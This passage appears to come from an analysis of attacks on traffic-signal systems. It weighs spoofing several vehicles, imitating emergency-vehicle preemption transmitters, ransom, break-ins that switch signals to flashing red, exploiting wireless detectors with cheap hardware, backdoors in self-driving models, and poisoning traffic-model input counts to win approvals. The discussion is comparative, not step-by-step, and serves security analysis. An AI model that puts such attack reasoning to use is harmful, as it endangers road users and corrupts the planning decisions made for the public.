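A driver would save very little time by posing as several vehicles. In the Monaco simulation, drivers who always posed as ten vehicles cut their average wait by 13.3 seconds. Over two trips a day and 250 working days, that saves each driver less than two hours a year. Schneier's *A Device to Turn Traffic Lights Green* describes a more direct method, in which a hacker reprogrammed a handheld device to imitate the transmitters that emergency vehicles use to request a green light.

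Stern warns that criminals could hold a city to ransom by disrupting its signals. They would need to cause harm that the city notices and that they can stop once it pays. Poisoning a forecasting model suits this poorly, because the city might not notice the effect and the attacker couldn't remove it without retraining the model. Locking the agency's computers would work better, whether or not any of its signals learn from data.

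Someone who wants to cause the most disruption would probably prefer a break-in too. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of downtown Austin in which switching a few signals to flashing red raised total delay by more than 400 percent. This can't be compared directly with the 23 percent at Mcity, which covers one junction, but an intruder can clearly do more than someone who fakes a single car. In the simulation, attacking more than about 20 signals added little disruption because the network was already jammed.

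Sending false live data still suits an attacker who can't break in or is afraid of getting caught, and it can be cheap. Infosec Institute's *Hacking traffic light systems* quotes Cesar Cerrudo, the IOActive researcher who found the flaws in wireless detectors, as saying that hardware costing $100 or less was enough to exploit them. Finding the flaws also took time and skill.

The insurance fraud in the self-driving car study makes less sense, because a fraudster could cause the same crash without a backdoor by braking suddenly in front of an ordinary driver.

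Training-time poisoning suits people who already handle the data and want a small, lasting error that nobody notices. Suppose a developer needs a traffic study to show that a junction can cope with a new shopping centre. A consultant could turn a refusal into an approval by lowering the peak counts from 1,000 vehicles an hour to 900 before they enter the city's traffic model. A contractor whose fee depends on reducing delay would have a similar reason to adjust the figures. Neither would need to break into anything or know how the model works, and if an auditor caught them, the case would probably be recorded as fraud.
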